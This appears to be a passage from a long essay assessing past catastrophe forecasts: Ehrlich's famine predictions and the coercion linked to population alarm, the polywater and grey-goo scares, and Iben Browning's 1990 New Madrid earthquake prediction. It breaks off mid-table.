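*American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (The Montreal Gazette, December 1967) reported a similar forecast by Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, who expected hundreds of millions of people to starve to death between 1970 and 1985. Five months later, in *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) brought the date forward. He began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over," and wrote that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.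 Later in the book he was less definite. He found it difficult to guess the scale of the famines, and thought they might begin in the early 1970s and would certainly begin by the early 1980s.

In the revised edition of 1971, Ehrlich spread the predicted hundreds of millions of deaths over the 1970s and 1980s. He added a more precise forecast that at least ten million people would starve in each year of the 1970s, and called this a "mere handful" compared with the numbers who would starve before 2000.

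Raymond Ewell, an expert on India, said that the country could not possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980, but added that it might by 1990. Ehrlich quoted him with approval, and critics often attribute the 1980 claim to Ehrlich himself.

### Who agreed

Paul Ehrlich understood how animal populations grow, but he was an outsider to demography and agricultural economics. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) describes his field as evolutionary and population biology, and he wrote his doctoral thesis on the classification of butterflies. The Paddocks were closer to the subject. The World Socialist Movement's *Threat of Famine*, a 1968 review, identifies them as an agronomist and a retired State Department official.

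Nobody seems to have polled the specialists at the time, but many had been just as pessimistic a few years earlier. In 1959 a Ford Foundation team of 13 American agricultural experts told the Indian government that by 1966 the country would be short 28 million tons of grain a year. Time's *Facing Starvation* reported their warning that millions might die in a crisis that no conceivable imports or rationing could meet. They were right to expect a shortage. The monsoon failed in 1965, and the harvest was disastrous. But the United States shipped nine million tons of wheat to India in 1966, a quarter of its crop, and mass starvation did not follow.

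By 1968 specialists disagreed with one another. Louis Bean, an agricultural economist, told a conference that Indian grain production had reached its maximum at 93 to 95 million tons, and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million for the next two or three years. Production was 94 million tons in the first year, 99.5 million in the second and 108 million in the third. Other economists in Washington concluded in March 1968 that India could raise its output by 5% a year, about enough to become self-sufficient within a decade. Ehrlich himself reported that a good harvest in 1967 had moved some experts at the Department of Agriculture from pessimism to "limited optimism".

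The demographer Dudley Kirk also dissented. In the winter 1968 issue of Stanford's magazine, he said he saw signs that birth rates in some poor countries were about to fall sharply. The same issue carried Ehrlich's article "World Population: A Battle Lost?"

The alarm began among agricultural experts, who had feared famine for a decade before Ehrlich and the Paddocks, who were outsiders, took it up. They stated it with more certainty, just as some of the experts were becoming more hopeful. Collins and Evans describe the same pattern among people just outside a specialist group.

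### Doubling people and doubling food

A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles at regular intervals. The interval is roughly:

doubling time in years ≈ 70 ÷ annual growth in per cent

A population growing 2% a year doubles in 35 years. Ehrlich put the doubling time at 37 years for the world and 20 to 35 years for many poor countries. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food supply in that time just to maintain the same inadequate diet. Ehrlich believed that food production in poor countries had been falling behind population growth since about 1958 and had little chance of catching up.

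His population forecast was nearly right. His figures implied that the world's population would grow from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to about 7 billion in 2005, and the actual number in 2005 was about 6.6 billion. He was wrong about food and about how quickly population growth would slow. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in the year his book came out, but in 1971 he still saw "no sign" that most poor countries were moving towards smaller families.

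The new crops removed a physical limit on yields. Traditional wheat is tall, and when farmers give it a lot of fertiliser, the heavy heads pull the stalks over. In Mexico, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry much more grain. They needed fertiliser and usually irrigation, but a farmer who had both could double a field's yield in a single season. A forecast based on the slow improvement of earlier years could not allow for such a jump.

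The forecasters knew about these varieties. Ehrlich called them a hopeful sign but said it was too early to judge them, and in 1971 he wrote that they could gain "only a decade or two". The PorPor Books Blog notes that the Paddocks also knew of Borlaug's work and thought it would not be enough to save India or Egypt. The Paddocks had a fair reason for caution, having observed that scientists who said something would turn up usually expected it in a field other than their own.

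Trumbo found other faults in *Famine 1975!*. One diagram set a steeply rising curve of population beside a curve of food per person, which exaggerated the problem because food per person already accounts for population growth. The food curve fluctuated until 1965 and then plunged, but the plunge was only a projection. The Paddocks also assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would keep refusing to give food away even during a worldwide famine. Trumbo still thought their central theme plausible, because almost any data on food and population at the time looked bad. An intelligent reader without special knowledge could therefore have spotted the errors and believed the forecast anyway.

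### What happened to food, births and famine

The world figures since 1970 come from the United Nations, its Food and Agriculture Organization, and historians' estimates of famine deaths. All are rounded, and the last column is the least certain.

| Year | Cereal yield (tons per hectare) | Food supply (calories per person per day) | Births per woman | Famine deaths in the decade that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
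| 1970 | 1.8 | 2,400 | 4.8 | 3 to 4 million |
| 1980 | 2.2 | 2,500 | 3.7 | 1 to 2 million |
| 1990 | 2.8 | 2,600 | 3.3 | 1 to 2 million |
| 2000 | 3.1 | 2,700 | 2.7 | About 3 million, mostly disputed deaths in the Congo war |
| 2010 | 3.6 | 2,850 | 2.6 | Under 1 million |
| 2020 | 4.1 | 2,950 | 2.3 | Decade not over |

Famines killed roughly five million people in the 1970s and 1980s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions forecast. This comparison is a little unfair to Ehrlich, who also counted people who die in ordinary years from diseases they would have survived with enough food. Nobody records those deaths reliably, but in 2009 he estimated that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. Even if that is right, it is 5 to 7.5 million a year over four decades, fewer than the ten million a year he had forecast for the 1970s.

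His forecast about the death rate avoids this problem, because a death counts whatever its cause. He said nothing could prevent a substantial increase, but the world's death rate fell from about 13 per thousand people a year around 1970 to about 10 in the late 1980s.

India's population grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, but the country never ran out of food, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India*. Its grain harvest rose by a little over a third, from 95 million tons in 1967–68 to about 130 million in 1980–81. The population grew by about a third in the same period, so grain per person hardly increased. Many Indians remained hungry, though the country avoided mass famine.

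In the mid-1970s the Paddocks briefly seemed right. Food prices soared after poor harvests in several regions, and there was famine in Africa and Bangladesh. In 1975 triage had enough support that Alan Berg wrote a reply to it, *Fear of Trying* (1975), a draft now in the World Bank's archives. But the 1974 famine in Bangladesh, which may have killed a million people, was not the kind the Paddocks had forecast. The economist Amartya Sen found that the country had more food per person that year than in other recent years. Floods had put farm labourers out of work just as the price of rice rose, so they couldn't afford to eat. The United States also held back food aid because Bangladesh had sold jute to Cuba. Sen has argued that democracies with a free press almost never have major famines, because ignoring one is too great a political risk for their governments. The forecasters had looked mainly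 at food per person and gave little weight to wages or politics.

### Did the alarm avert the famines?

If the warnings had set off the spread of the new crops, the famines might count as an averted catastrophe. The dates show that the two books came too late for this:

- In 1960 two American foundations set up a rice research institute in the Philippines.
- In 1965 India imported 250 tons of Borlaug's wheat seed, and in 1966 it imported 18,000 tons.
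- In 1966 the institute in the Philippines released IR8, a short, high-yielding rice.
- In the spring of 1968 Indian farmers harvested 16.5 million tons of wheat, about a third more than their previous record.
- In May 1968 *The Population Bomb* appeared.

An earlier, quieter alarm among specialists did lead to action. In November 1965, after the monsoon failed, the American secretary of agriculture asked Lester Brown, an analyst in his department, to draft a plan for Indian farming. Earth Policy Institute's *Feeding Everyone Well* records that President Johnson wanted India to agree to carry out such a plan promptly in exchange for massive food relief. The foundations that paid for the new seeds had also acted partly from fear of famine. The outsiders' version of the warning reached the public after these efforts had begun.

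It is uncertain how bad things would have been without the new crops. In 2003 the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated that if poor countries had gone without improved varieties since 1965, their people would have had 13 to 14% fewer calories. This estimate accounts for farmers elsewhere growing more in response to higher prices. Such a shortfall would have caused much more malnutrition and many early deaths, but probably not hundreds of millions of deaths in a decade. The new crops therefore averted a real part of the danger, but the forecast was still overblown.

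The new crops also had limits. *It's a Revolution All Right*, an early 1970s report for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, described large gains in the Far East and the Punjab, but signs elsewhere that food output might have fallen. United Nations economists had expected rural incomes to rise but found no real evidence that they had.

The two books' main advice to the United States would have made famine more likely. Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of the Paddocks' triage. If the American government had cut off food to India in 1966, when the harvest had failed and farmers had planted very little land with the new seeds, it might have caused the disaster the Paddocks thought inevitable.

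### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought people find substitutes for scarce materials and better ways to produce them, so raw materials get cheaper in the long run. Ehrlich had written that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. In 1980 Simon challenged him to bet instead on the prices of raw materials, which they could both measure. Ehrlich could choose any raw materials whose prices governments did not control, including grain, and any date more than a year away.

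Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and a ten-year period. On paper they bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by about 800 million during the decade, but the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had lost more than half their real value.

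Simon was partly lucky. Metal prices were high in 1980, after a decade of inflation and oil shocks, and the price of tin collapsed in 1985 when an international cartel ran out of money. Economists later reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than 60% of them. Prices over a decade depend heavily on booms, recessions and wars, so the outcome of one bet is weak evidence for either man's theory. It is even weaker evidence about famine, because the bet was on metals rather than food. Harvest and death records are a much better test of Ehrlich's forecasts.

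### Ehrlich's defence and his obituaries

Ehrlich never accepted that the book had been badly wrong. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who wrote it with him, said perhaps its most serious flaw was being "much too optimistic about the future". They pointed to later threats to the climate and other species, and said the book had succeeded in drawing attention to them. In 2015 he said his language would be even more apocalyptic if he wrote it again. He also described his forecasts as illustrations and suggested that warnings like his had led people to prevent some of the harm.

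The first of these arguments has some force, since Ehrlich had written in 1968 that environmental damage might eventually kill more people than a shortage of food. But it supports a different claim from the one on his first page, which gave a date and a number. The argument that his warning prompted prevention fails for the new crops, because those crops came before it. It is more plausible for birth rates, although Ehrlich gave other reasons for their fall. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reported in 2008 that he credited the education of women, new jobs for them, contraception and the rising cost of large families, most of which came about without compulsion.

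Ehrlich died in March 2026, and writers still disagree about him. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) calls him a scientific crusader who believed that scientists have a responsibility to speak out. Nature's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026) credits him with alerting the public to environmental decline but holds that his overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. In November the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published a tribute that gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) objected that the tribute left out the policies Ehrlich recommended.

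### Sterilisation in India

Ehrlich argued in his book's last chapter that his proposals would benefit humanity even if he was mistaken. This argument is weak because some of the proposals involved force and were not as harmless as contraception and better farming. He used the phrase "coercion in a good cause" for what he thought the United States should have done when the Indian minister Sripati Chandrasekhar suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, which was to press India to go ahead and to send helicopters, doctors and surgical instruments.

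India did use coercion a few years later. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, pushed a campaign of mass sterilisation. Officials had quotas, and some made ration cards conditional on the operation. Demsas reports that the government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977. Some died from botched operations or infections in crowded camps, and an official inquiry counted 1,774 deaths. Voters removed Gandhi from office in March 1977, partly because of the campaign.

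The Breakthrough Institute observes that the campaign did not slow India's population growth, which was about 24% over the decade. A ten-year figure is a crude measure of the effect of a campaign that lasted less than two years, and the operations must have prevented some births. But India fed its people without any large fall in population growth, so the campaign was not needed to prevent famine.

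Demsas is right that the policies Ehrlich advocated came to pass, but the order of events makes it doubtful that he caused them. India had had a national family planning programme since 1952. Chandrasekhar, a demographer by training, made his proposal before Ehrlich's book came out, and Ehrlich was endorsing it. The wider alarm about population, which specialists and foreign governments shared, had much more influence. Foreign donors paid for part of India's programme and urged it to do more, and in November 1976 Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited India and praised its efforts. Yet donors had been urging India to control its population for a decade, and it adopted compulsion on this scale only after the emergency removed the courts, newspapers and elections that would have stopped it. Ehrlich's book helped to make coercion respectable in the West, but there is no good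 evidence that it influenced Indian officials.

### Song Jian and China's one-child policy

The link between alarm and policy is closer in China, although the alarm came from a different forecast. Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who interviewed many of the people involved, traces the link in her book *Just One Child*. At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, Song Jian, an expert on missile control, met European engineers who were applying control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, to population. Their work drew on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome. In the report's computer models, the world economy collapsed within a century as resources ran out.

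Song treated a population somewhat like a missile. The number of people of each age was the state of the system, and the birth rate was the control, to be set so that the population reached a chosen size. He and his colleagues had access to the missile ministry's computers, while China's few demographers worked largely by hand. Song's group calculated that if women went on having three children each, China would have more than four billion people by 2080. They put the ideal population at 650 to 700 million, well below the existing one, and concluded that to reach it, nearly every couple should have one child.

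The calculation relied on doubtful assumptions. China's birth rate had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979, under a campaign for later marriage and smaller families, so there was little reason to expect women to keep having three children each for another century. The ideal population size was based on rough guesses about future food, water and living standards. People, unlike missiles, could also evade orders, for example by hiding pregnancies. Some Chinese social scientists warned that the plan would be cruel to villagers, who relied on sons in old age, and would leave too few young people to support the old. In Greenhalgh's account, they lost the argument because Mao's government had suppressed their disciplines for years, while the weapons scientists had great prestige and friends among the leadership. In September 1980 the Communist Party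 publicly asked its members to have only one child.

Enforcement was harshest in 1983, when doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations, many of them on women who had no choice. The government did not allow all couples a second child until 2016.

The demographers Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu think Greenhalgh gives Song too much credit. They argue that senior leaders had decided on strict limits before they saw his projections, because they wanted income per person to rise quickly, and that officials in some provinces were already promoting one child per couple in 1979. On this view, his equations justified a decision that politicians had already made. The two accounts are partly compatible. The leaders probably wanted much slower population growth in any case, and Song's figures made a limit of one child look like a scientific necessity when a limit of two, with longer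 gaps between births, might have satisfied them. Ehrlich's book contributed at most to the general fear of population growth that Song met in Europe.

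## Polywater and self-copying nanomachines

Ehrlich's famine forecast was about the human population, which was doubling every few decades. Two other alarms were about things that might multiply much faster by turning ordinary matter into more of themselves, as a strangelet would. One was polywater, a new form of water that chemists thought they had found in the 1960s. The other was "grey goo", a mass of microscopic machines that copy themselves.

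### A liquid that grew in glass tubes

In 1961 Nikolai Fedyakin, a physicist in the Russian town of Kostroma, sealed water inside very fine glass tubes. Small new columns of liquid appeared near the ends of the tubes and grew while the original column shrank. Boris Deryagin, a leading chemist in Moscow, took up the work and found that the liquid was denser than water and as thick as syrup. It froze at about −40 °C and boiled only at 150 °C or more. According to the magazine Distillations, the British scientist J. D. Bernal told him it was "the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century".

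In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott, Robert Stromberg and two colleagues in the United States published the liquid's infrared spectrum, which depends on the bonds between its atoms. The spectrum didn't match that of any known substance. They concluded that the liquid was a polymer, made of many water molecules joined together, and called it polywater (Rothenberg 1969, *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O*).

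If this polymer was more stable than ordinary water, a speck of it might act as a seed and turn the water around it into more polymer. Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, raised this danger in a letter to Nature that October. Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp* recounts that he told scientists to "treat it as the most deadly virus until its safety is established" and warned that it would be too late to act once specks of the polymer had spread through the soil. He thought the Earth might end up like Venus. Polywater had become worldwide news only the month before, and The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* suggests that the press would soon have dropped the subject without his letter. *The curious history of polywater* (2021) describes how people compared the liquid to Vonnegut's ice-nine and wondered what would happen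 if someone flushed it down a toilet.

Donahoe seems to have had no part in the experiments, so he was an outsider to them, but his fear depended on a claim made by specialists, who did not share the fear. Bernal and others wrote replies to Nature, and Lippincott thought the danger slight. Time's *Unnatural Water* added that all the polywater made so far would fill little more than a thimble, though the small amount was not reassuring if a speck was enough to start the disaster Donahoe feared.

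Evidence from nature was more reassuring. Polywater seemed to need only water vapour and a surface of glass or quartz, and water has been condensing in damp sand and cracked quartz for billions of years without turning the oceans into polywater. The comparison was imperfect, since laboratories used freshly made tubes in a vacuum. The physicist Richard Feynman also objected that if turning water into polywater released energy, some animal would have evolved to drink water, excrete polywater and live on the energy released. Animals haven't evolved to use every source of energy, but this one would have been very easy to use.

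### Silica and sweat

Some specialists had doubted from the start that the liquid was pure. In September 1969 Physics Today quoted a chemical physicist who had studied water for many years and suspected that silicates had got into the samples during preparation. Another group had already made the same guess but hesitated because Deryagin had used quartz tubes, which should not have dissolved.

Denis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Laboratories, found sodium and other contaminants in his samples. After a game of handball he wrung the sweat out of his shirt, boiled it down and measured its infrared spectrum, which closely matched that of polywater. When researchers cleaned their tubes thoroughly, they got ordinary water. By October 1970, both experimenters and theorists were disputing that the polymer existed (Rothenberg 1970, *Anomalous water*). Deryagin did not concede until 1973. Physics Today's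 *Anomalous water an end to the anomaly* reports that his own group had by then found silicon or other impurities in even its cleanest samples.

Contamination also explains why the new columns grew. Water evaporates more slowly when something is dissolved in it, so vapour left the pure column and condensed in the impure one. Salt goes damp in humid air for the same reason. The impure liquid did not convert the pure water it took in, but was diluted by it and became more like ordinary water.

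Donahoe's alarm was unfounded because polywater did not exist. His error was to believe the specialists, and his request for caution would have been reasonable if they had been right. *Polywater and EZ water* counts more than 500 publications on the subject by these specialists and their critics between 1962 and 1974.

### Thirty-six doublings

Grey goo began as a calculation about machines that nobody had built. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described "assemblers", devices smaller than a cell that would build things by putting molecules in place. An assembler with a small computer and a tape of instructions could also build a copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the calculation. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for the whole machine and assumed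 that it could place a million atoms a second, so each copy would take 1,000 seconds. Every copy would then start copying itself too. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which is enough for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

These 69 billion machines would weigh only about a milligram. But another 30 doublings would bring them to more than a ton, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler added that the bottle of chemicals feeding them would be empty long before then. Elsewhere in the book he imagined machines without that limit, tough "bacteria" that could eat almost anything and reduce all life to dust within days.

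The physicist Freeman Dyson had already warned in a 1972 lecture that self-reproducing machines, used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only while the machines have everything they need to keep copying themselves. By the same arithmetic, the descendants of one bacterium dividing every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in under two days. Bacteria have had more than three billion years to do this, but they always run out of food, poison their surroundings or get eaten first. They are a good test of whether such growth can continue, but a weaker test of Drexler's fear, because he thought engineers could design something hardier than anything that had evolved.

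Crowding also slows growth, because only the machines at the edge of a dense colony can reach fresh material. The colony then spreads outwards at a steady speed instead of growing exponentially.

Mistakes in copying would also matter. Suppose that a machine puts one atom in a billion in the wrong place, and that any mistake ruins the copy. With a billion atoms to place, the chance of a working copy is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%. The number of working machines would then grow by 37% in each round instead of doubling, and ten hours would produce:

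1.37³⁶ ≈ 80,000

That is almost a million times fewer than Drexler's figure. Growth is still exponential, though, so errors at this rate would only delay the machines. Energy, raw materials and waste heat set firmer limits.

### How fast, and how unnoticed

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate those limits in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He assumed that the machines would consist largely of carbon and would get it by eating living things, which also contain energy. Rock contains little carbon or energy. He thought that the smallest machine able to do this would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself.

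The most important limit is heat. Building with carbon would release about 100 million joules per kilogram, and living things weigh about 5×10¹⁵ kilograms in total, so converting all of them would release 5×10²³ joules. The planet gets rid of extra heat by warming up and radiating more. If it warmed by 4 °C, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than before:

5×10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5×10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months

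Machines that worked faster would make the planet hotter and be easier to notice. Each of the times below takes account of only one limit.

| Condition | Shortest time to convert all living matter |
|---|---|
| Unlimited food and energy, 100 seconds per copy | About 2 hours |
| Spread at wind speed from one place | About a month |
| Spread at wind speed from a million places at once | About 40 minutes |
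| Waste heat warms the planet by 4 °C | About 20 months |
| Waste heat brings the planet close to boiling point | About 12 days |
| The same temperature, with machines that give off a thousandth of the heat | About 17 minutes |

The last figure shows how much depends on the machines' efficiency. Freitas knew of no design that could come near it, and even after billions of years of evolution, plants and other organisms that capture carbon use about 38 million joules per kilogram of carbon. Some designs would also have to wait for scarce elements, and waiting for sulphur alone could make copying up to 41 times slower.

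Self-copying machines that worked slowly enough to escape heat sensors would need many years to consume the world's living matter, and people could find them in that time by sampling soil and water. Forests and plankton would also keep growing back, and the machines might never outpace that regrowth if they consumed too little each year. The threshold is somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year.

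His "grey dust" case is much less comforting. The dust would float in the air, build itself from carbon dioxide, nitrogen and water vapour, and run on sunlight. If it started everywhere at once and copied itself every 46 minutes, it could blot out the Sun in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect a 1% dimming only three and a half hours before the Sun was blotted out. He hoped that dust monitors would give earlier warning, and proposed stationing 88 kilograms of defensive machines at each of a million sites to sweep the air with very fine nets. These defences would require technology as advanced as the dust, and somebody would have to build them first. His conclusion that every scenario appears to allow early detection is well supported for machines that consume forests but optimistic for dust.

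### From Wired to the Royal Society

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a much larger audience in April 2000 with his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The essay grouped nanomachines with engineered organisms and intelligent robots. All three might copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious person could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Joy was a distinguished programmer but an outsider to chemistry, and he took the mechanism from Drexler's book. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes 2007) describes how he proposed that people "relinquish" the dangerous technologies and how his essay introduced many campaign groups to such fears. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety questions were settled.

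Freitas and Merkle replied that a ban would fail and mostly slow the responsible groups that might develop defences. Joy thought a global shield of defensive nanomachines was itself too dangerous to deploy. Both sides assumed a technology that did not exist, so neither had evidence about how attack and defence would compare.

In Britain the alarm became associated with Prince Charles, whose concern about nanotechnology led in 2003 to "banner headlines" about robots turning the planet into grey goo, according to a member of the Royal Society's working group writing in Physics World. In July 2004 Charles wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that such robots would devour the planet. He was worried about ordinary harm to health, and *When small is not always beautiful* reports that he compared the possible consequences to those of thalidomide, a morning-sickness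 drug that caused birth defects.

The government had already asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, appeared on 29 July 2004. It found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could make self-copying nanomachines, and no sign that industry wanted to. It instead called for immediate research on nanoparticles, tiny grains of material whose effects on health and the environment were uncertain. This was a good answer to people who feared the research of the time, which was mostly on particles, coatings and electronics, but a weaker one to Drexler, who had been writing about machines that might take decades to develop.

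### Fingers, enzymes and water

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that Drexler's assemblers could never work. In 2001 he wrote that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Smalley also feared that talk of disaster would make nanotechnology lose public support, but his objections were about chemistry and have to be judged on that basis.

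*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between the two men. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers Smalley objected to. He said an assembler would hold whole molecules in the right position and let them react, while the atoms in each molecule stayed bonded to their neighbours. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) build precise structures without fingers.

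Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work in water and can't make steel, silicon crystals, or most of the other materials that machines need. He asked Drexler to describe any other chemistry he had in mind that worked without water. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together, and controlling their positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably.

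Drexler had the stronger case about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was much harder to answer. Drexler could point to calculations and a few simple reactions, but not to a working machine of even modest complexity. According to Freitas and Merkle, Congress ordered a study in 2003 of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, after dropping the House of Representatives' request to examine the release of self-replicating machines. The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or efficiency that such manufacturing might achieve.

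Even if Smalley was right, his argument only makes self-copying machines built of diamond or metal unlikely. It doesn't show that engineered replicators are impossible, since every bacterium is a water-based machine that builds copies of itself from what it finds around it.

### A factory that stays on the desk

In their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Chris Phoenix and Drexler gave a different reason not to expect grey goo. They argued that the best way to make things with molecular machinery would be a factory about the size of a desktop printer, with its tiny machines fixed in place. One factory could make the parts for another, so production could still grow exponentially, but only if somebody supplied purified chemicals, power and instructions.

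A runaway replicator would also have to move about, find food, digest many kinds of matter, carry its own instructions and survive outdoors. These abilities would be difficult to design and would make it worse at manufacturing, so an engineer who wanted a useful product would have no reason to build one. A factory accident would not create one either, just as a fault in a car plant would not produce a car that could find its own fuel.

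Some newspapers took this as a retraction. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an "obsolete distraction" but also wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. He thought the real danger was what people would deliberately do with powerful technology. Drexler had an interest in distancing his field from the scenario, but the engineering argument does not depend on his word. Freitas, who took the threat seriously, had also found it highly unlikely that such a machine would arise by accident.

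The argument from incentives does not cover people who want to cause destruction. Hobbyists have written many computer viruses for no profit, but a virus takes one person and a computer, while a foraging nanomachine would take a long programme of research. Phoenix and Drexler thought that anyone who could carry out that research could make other weapons more easily. They still wanted governments to ban the construction of such machines. Guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft say that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. One suggested safeguard was to make replicators depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not occur in nature.

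### What molecular machines can do now

Chemists have since built real molecular machines. In 2013 David Leigh's group at Manchester made a molecular ring that moved along a thread and joined amino acids in the order it reached them, as a ribosome does. It took hours to form each bond and could make only one short chain. In 2021 American researchers reported that clumps of frog cells could sweep loose cells into new clumps that did the same, but the process died out after a few generations. In 2023 a group at New York University described tiny DNA devices that, with controlled heating and ultraviolet light, assembled copies of themselves from strands the researchers supplied.

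These machines show that people can engineer some forms of self-copying. Like Phoenix and Drexler's factory, they all depend on ingredients and conditions that someone has to provide, and none can copy itself using only what it finds in the environment. The fear that ordinary nanotechnology research would release grey goo by accident was therefore unfounded, and since nobody was building such a machine, its absence was not due to precautions. The evidence does not show that a free-living artificial replicator is impossible. Whether one made of hard, dry materials could ever work is unresolved.

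The same danger could arise more easily from biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems and microbial predators might fail to recognize them, so the bacteria could spread widely. Several of the scientists had themselves worked towards making mirror cells, and they called on their colleagues to stop.

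## Iben Browning's earthquake prediction for December 1990

Iben Browning, a business consultant in New Mexico, gave a date for the disaster he predicted, unlike the people who feared polywater or grey goo. He said there was a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike the area around New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December 1990, give or take two days. He also gave Tokyo and the Hayward fault near San Francisco each a roughly 50% chance of a major earthquake at the same time.

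*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) is the United States Geological Survey's (USGS) account of the episode. Browning had a degree in mathematics and physics and a doctorate in zoology. He had no degree in climate science or seismology, though St. Louis Public Radio (2008) described him as a trained climatologist. He sold forecasts of the weather and its effects on business through a $225-a-year newsletter and to clients such as the brokerage PaineWebber.

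### The Moon as a trigger

The Moon and the Sun raise tides in solid rock as well as in the sea. The rock stretches by at most a sixteenth of an inch over 20 miles. The effect is greatest at new and full moon, when both bodies pull along the same line. Browning thought that an unusually strong tide could set off a fault that was already close to breaking.

In early December 1990 the full moon, the Moon's closest approach to Earth and its most northerly position all fell within three days. Browning calculated that the tide at 30 degrees north would be the strongest in 27 years. He also believed in a 179-year tidal cycle that had last peaked in the winter of 1811 to 1812, when three great earthquakes struck New Madrid. These calculations gave him only dates and bands of latitude. To choose places, he searched the scientific literature for faults that seismologists expected to break.

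The idea was plausible enough that scientists had been testing it since the 1840s, and some had found a correlation between tides and earthquakes. But several of these correlations disappeared when researchers looked for them in new data. One study of earthquakes worldwide found a link so weak that one earthquake in 80 could account for it.

Even if tides trigger some earthquakes, this tide was not unusual enough to justify the date. It was less than 1% stronger than one in December 1982 and slightly weaker than one in December 1964, and neither brought a significant earthquake. It would put only about 0.3 millibars more stress on the New Madrid fault than a tide in January 1988 had, and changes in the weather often add more than that.

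Browning's history was also wrong. The tidal peak that corresponded to the one in 1990 came at the end of 1813, after the great earthquakes. The first earthquake, in December 1811, coincided only with an ordinary high tide of the kind that comes every two weeks. The other two came close to tidal minima.

Seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake at New Madrid in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000. For Browning to be right, a fraction of a millibar of pressure would have had to make such an earthquake 30,000 times more likely.

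### Checking his record

Browning's reputation depended heavily on the claim that he had predicted the Loma Prieta earthquake, which struck near San Francisco on 17 October 1989. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the USGS, appointed 11 scientists to examine his claims. They reported on 18 October 1990, more than six weeks before the date he had predicted.

Browning had spoken to business executives in San Francisco a week before the Loma Prieta earthquake, and some of them remembered him forecasting it. But a transcript of the talk shows that he expected "several earthquakes around the world, Richter 6+", and perhaps a volcano or two, around 16 October, without mentioning California.

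A forecast like this is likely to come true by chance. The panel noted that the world had about 110 earthquakes a year of magnitude 6 or more, and about 11 of magnitude 7 or more. In a five-day window, the number of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more to expect is:

110 × 5 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.5

If earthquakes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−1.5), or about 78%.

| Earthquake anywhere in the world | Chance in three days | Chance in five days |
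|---|---|---|
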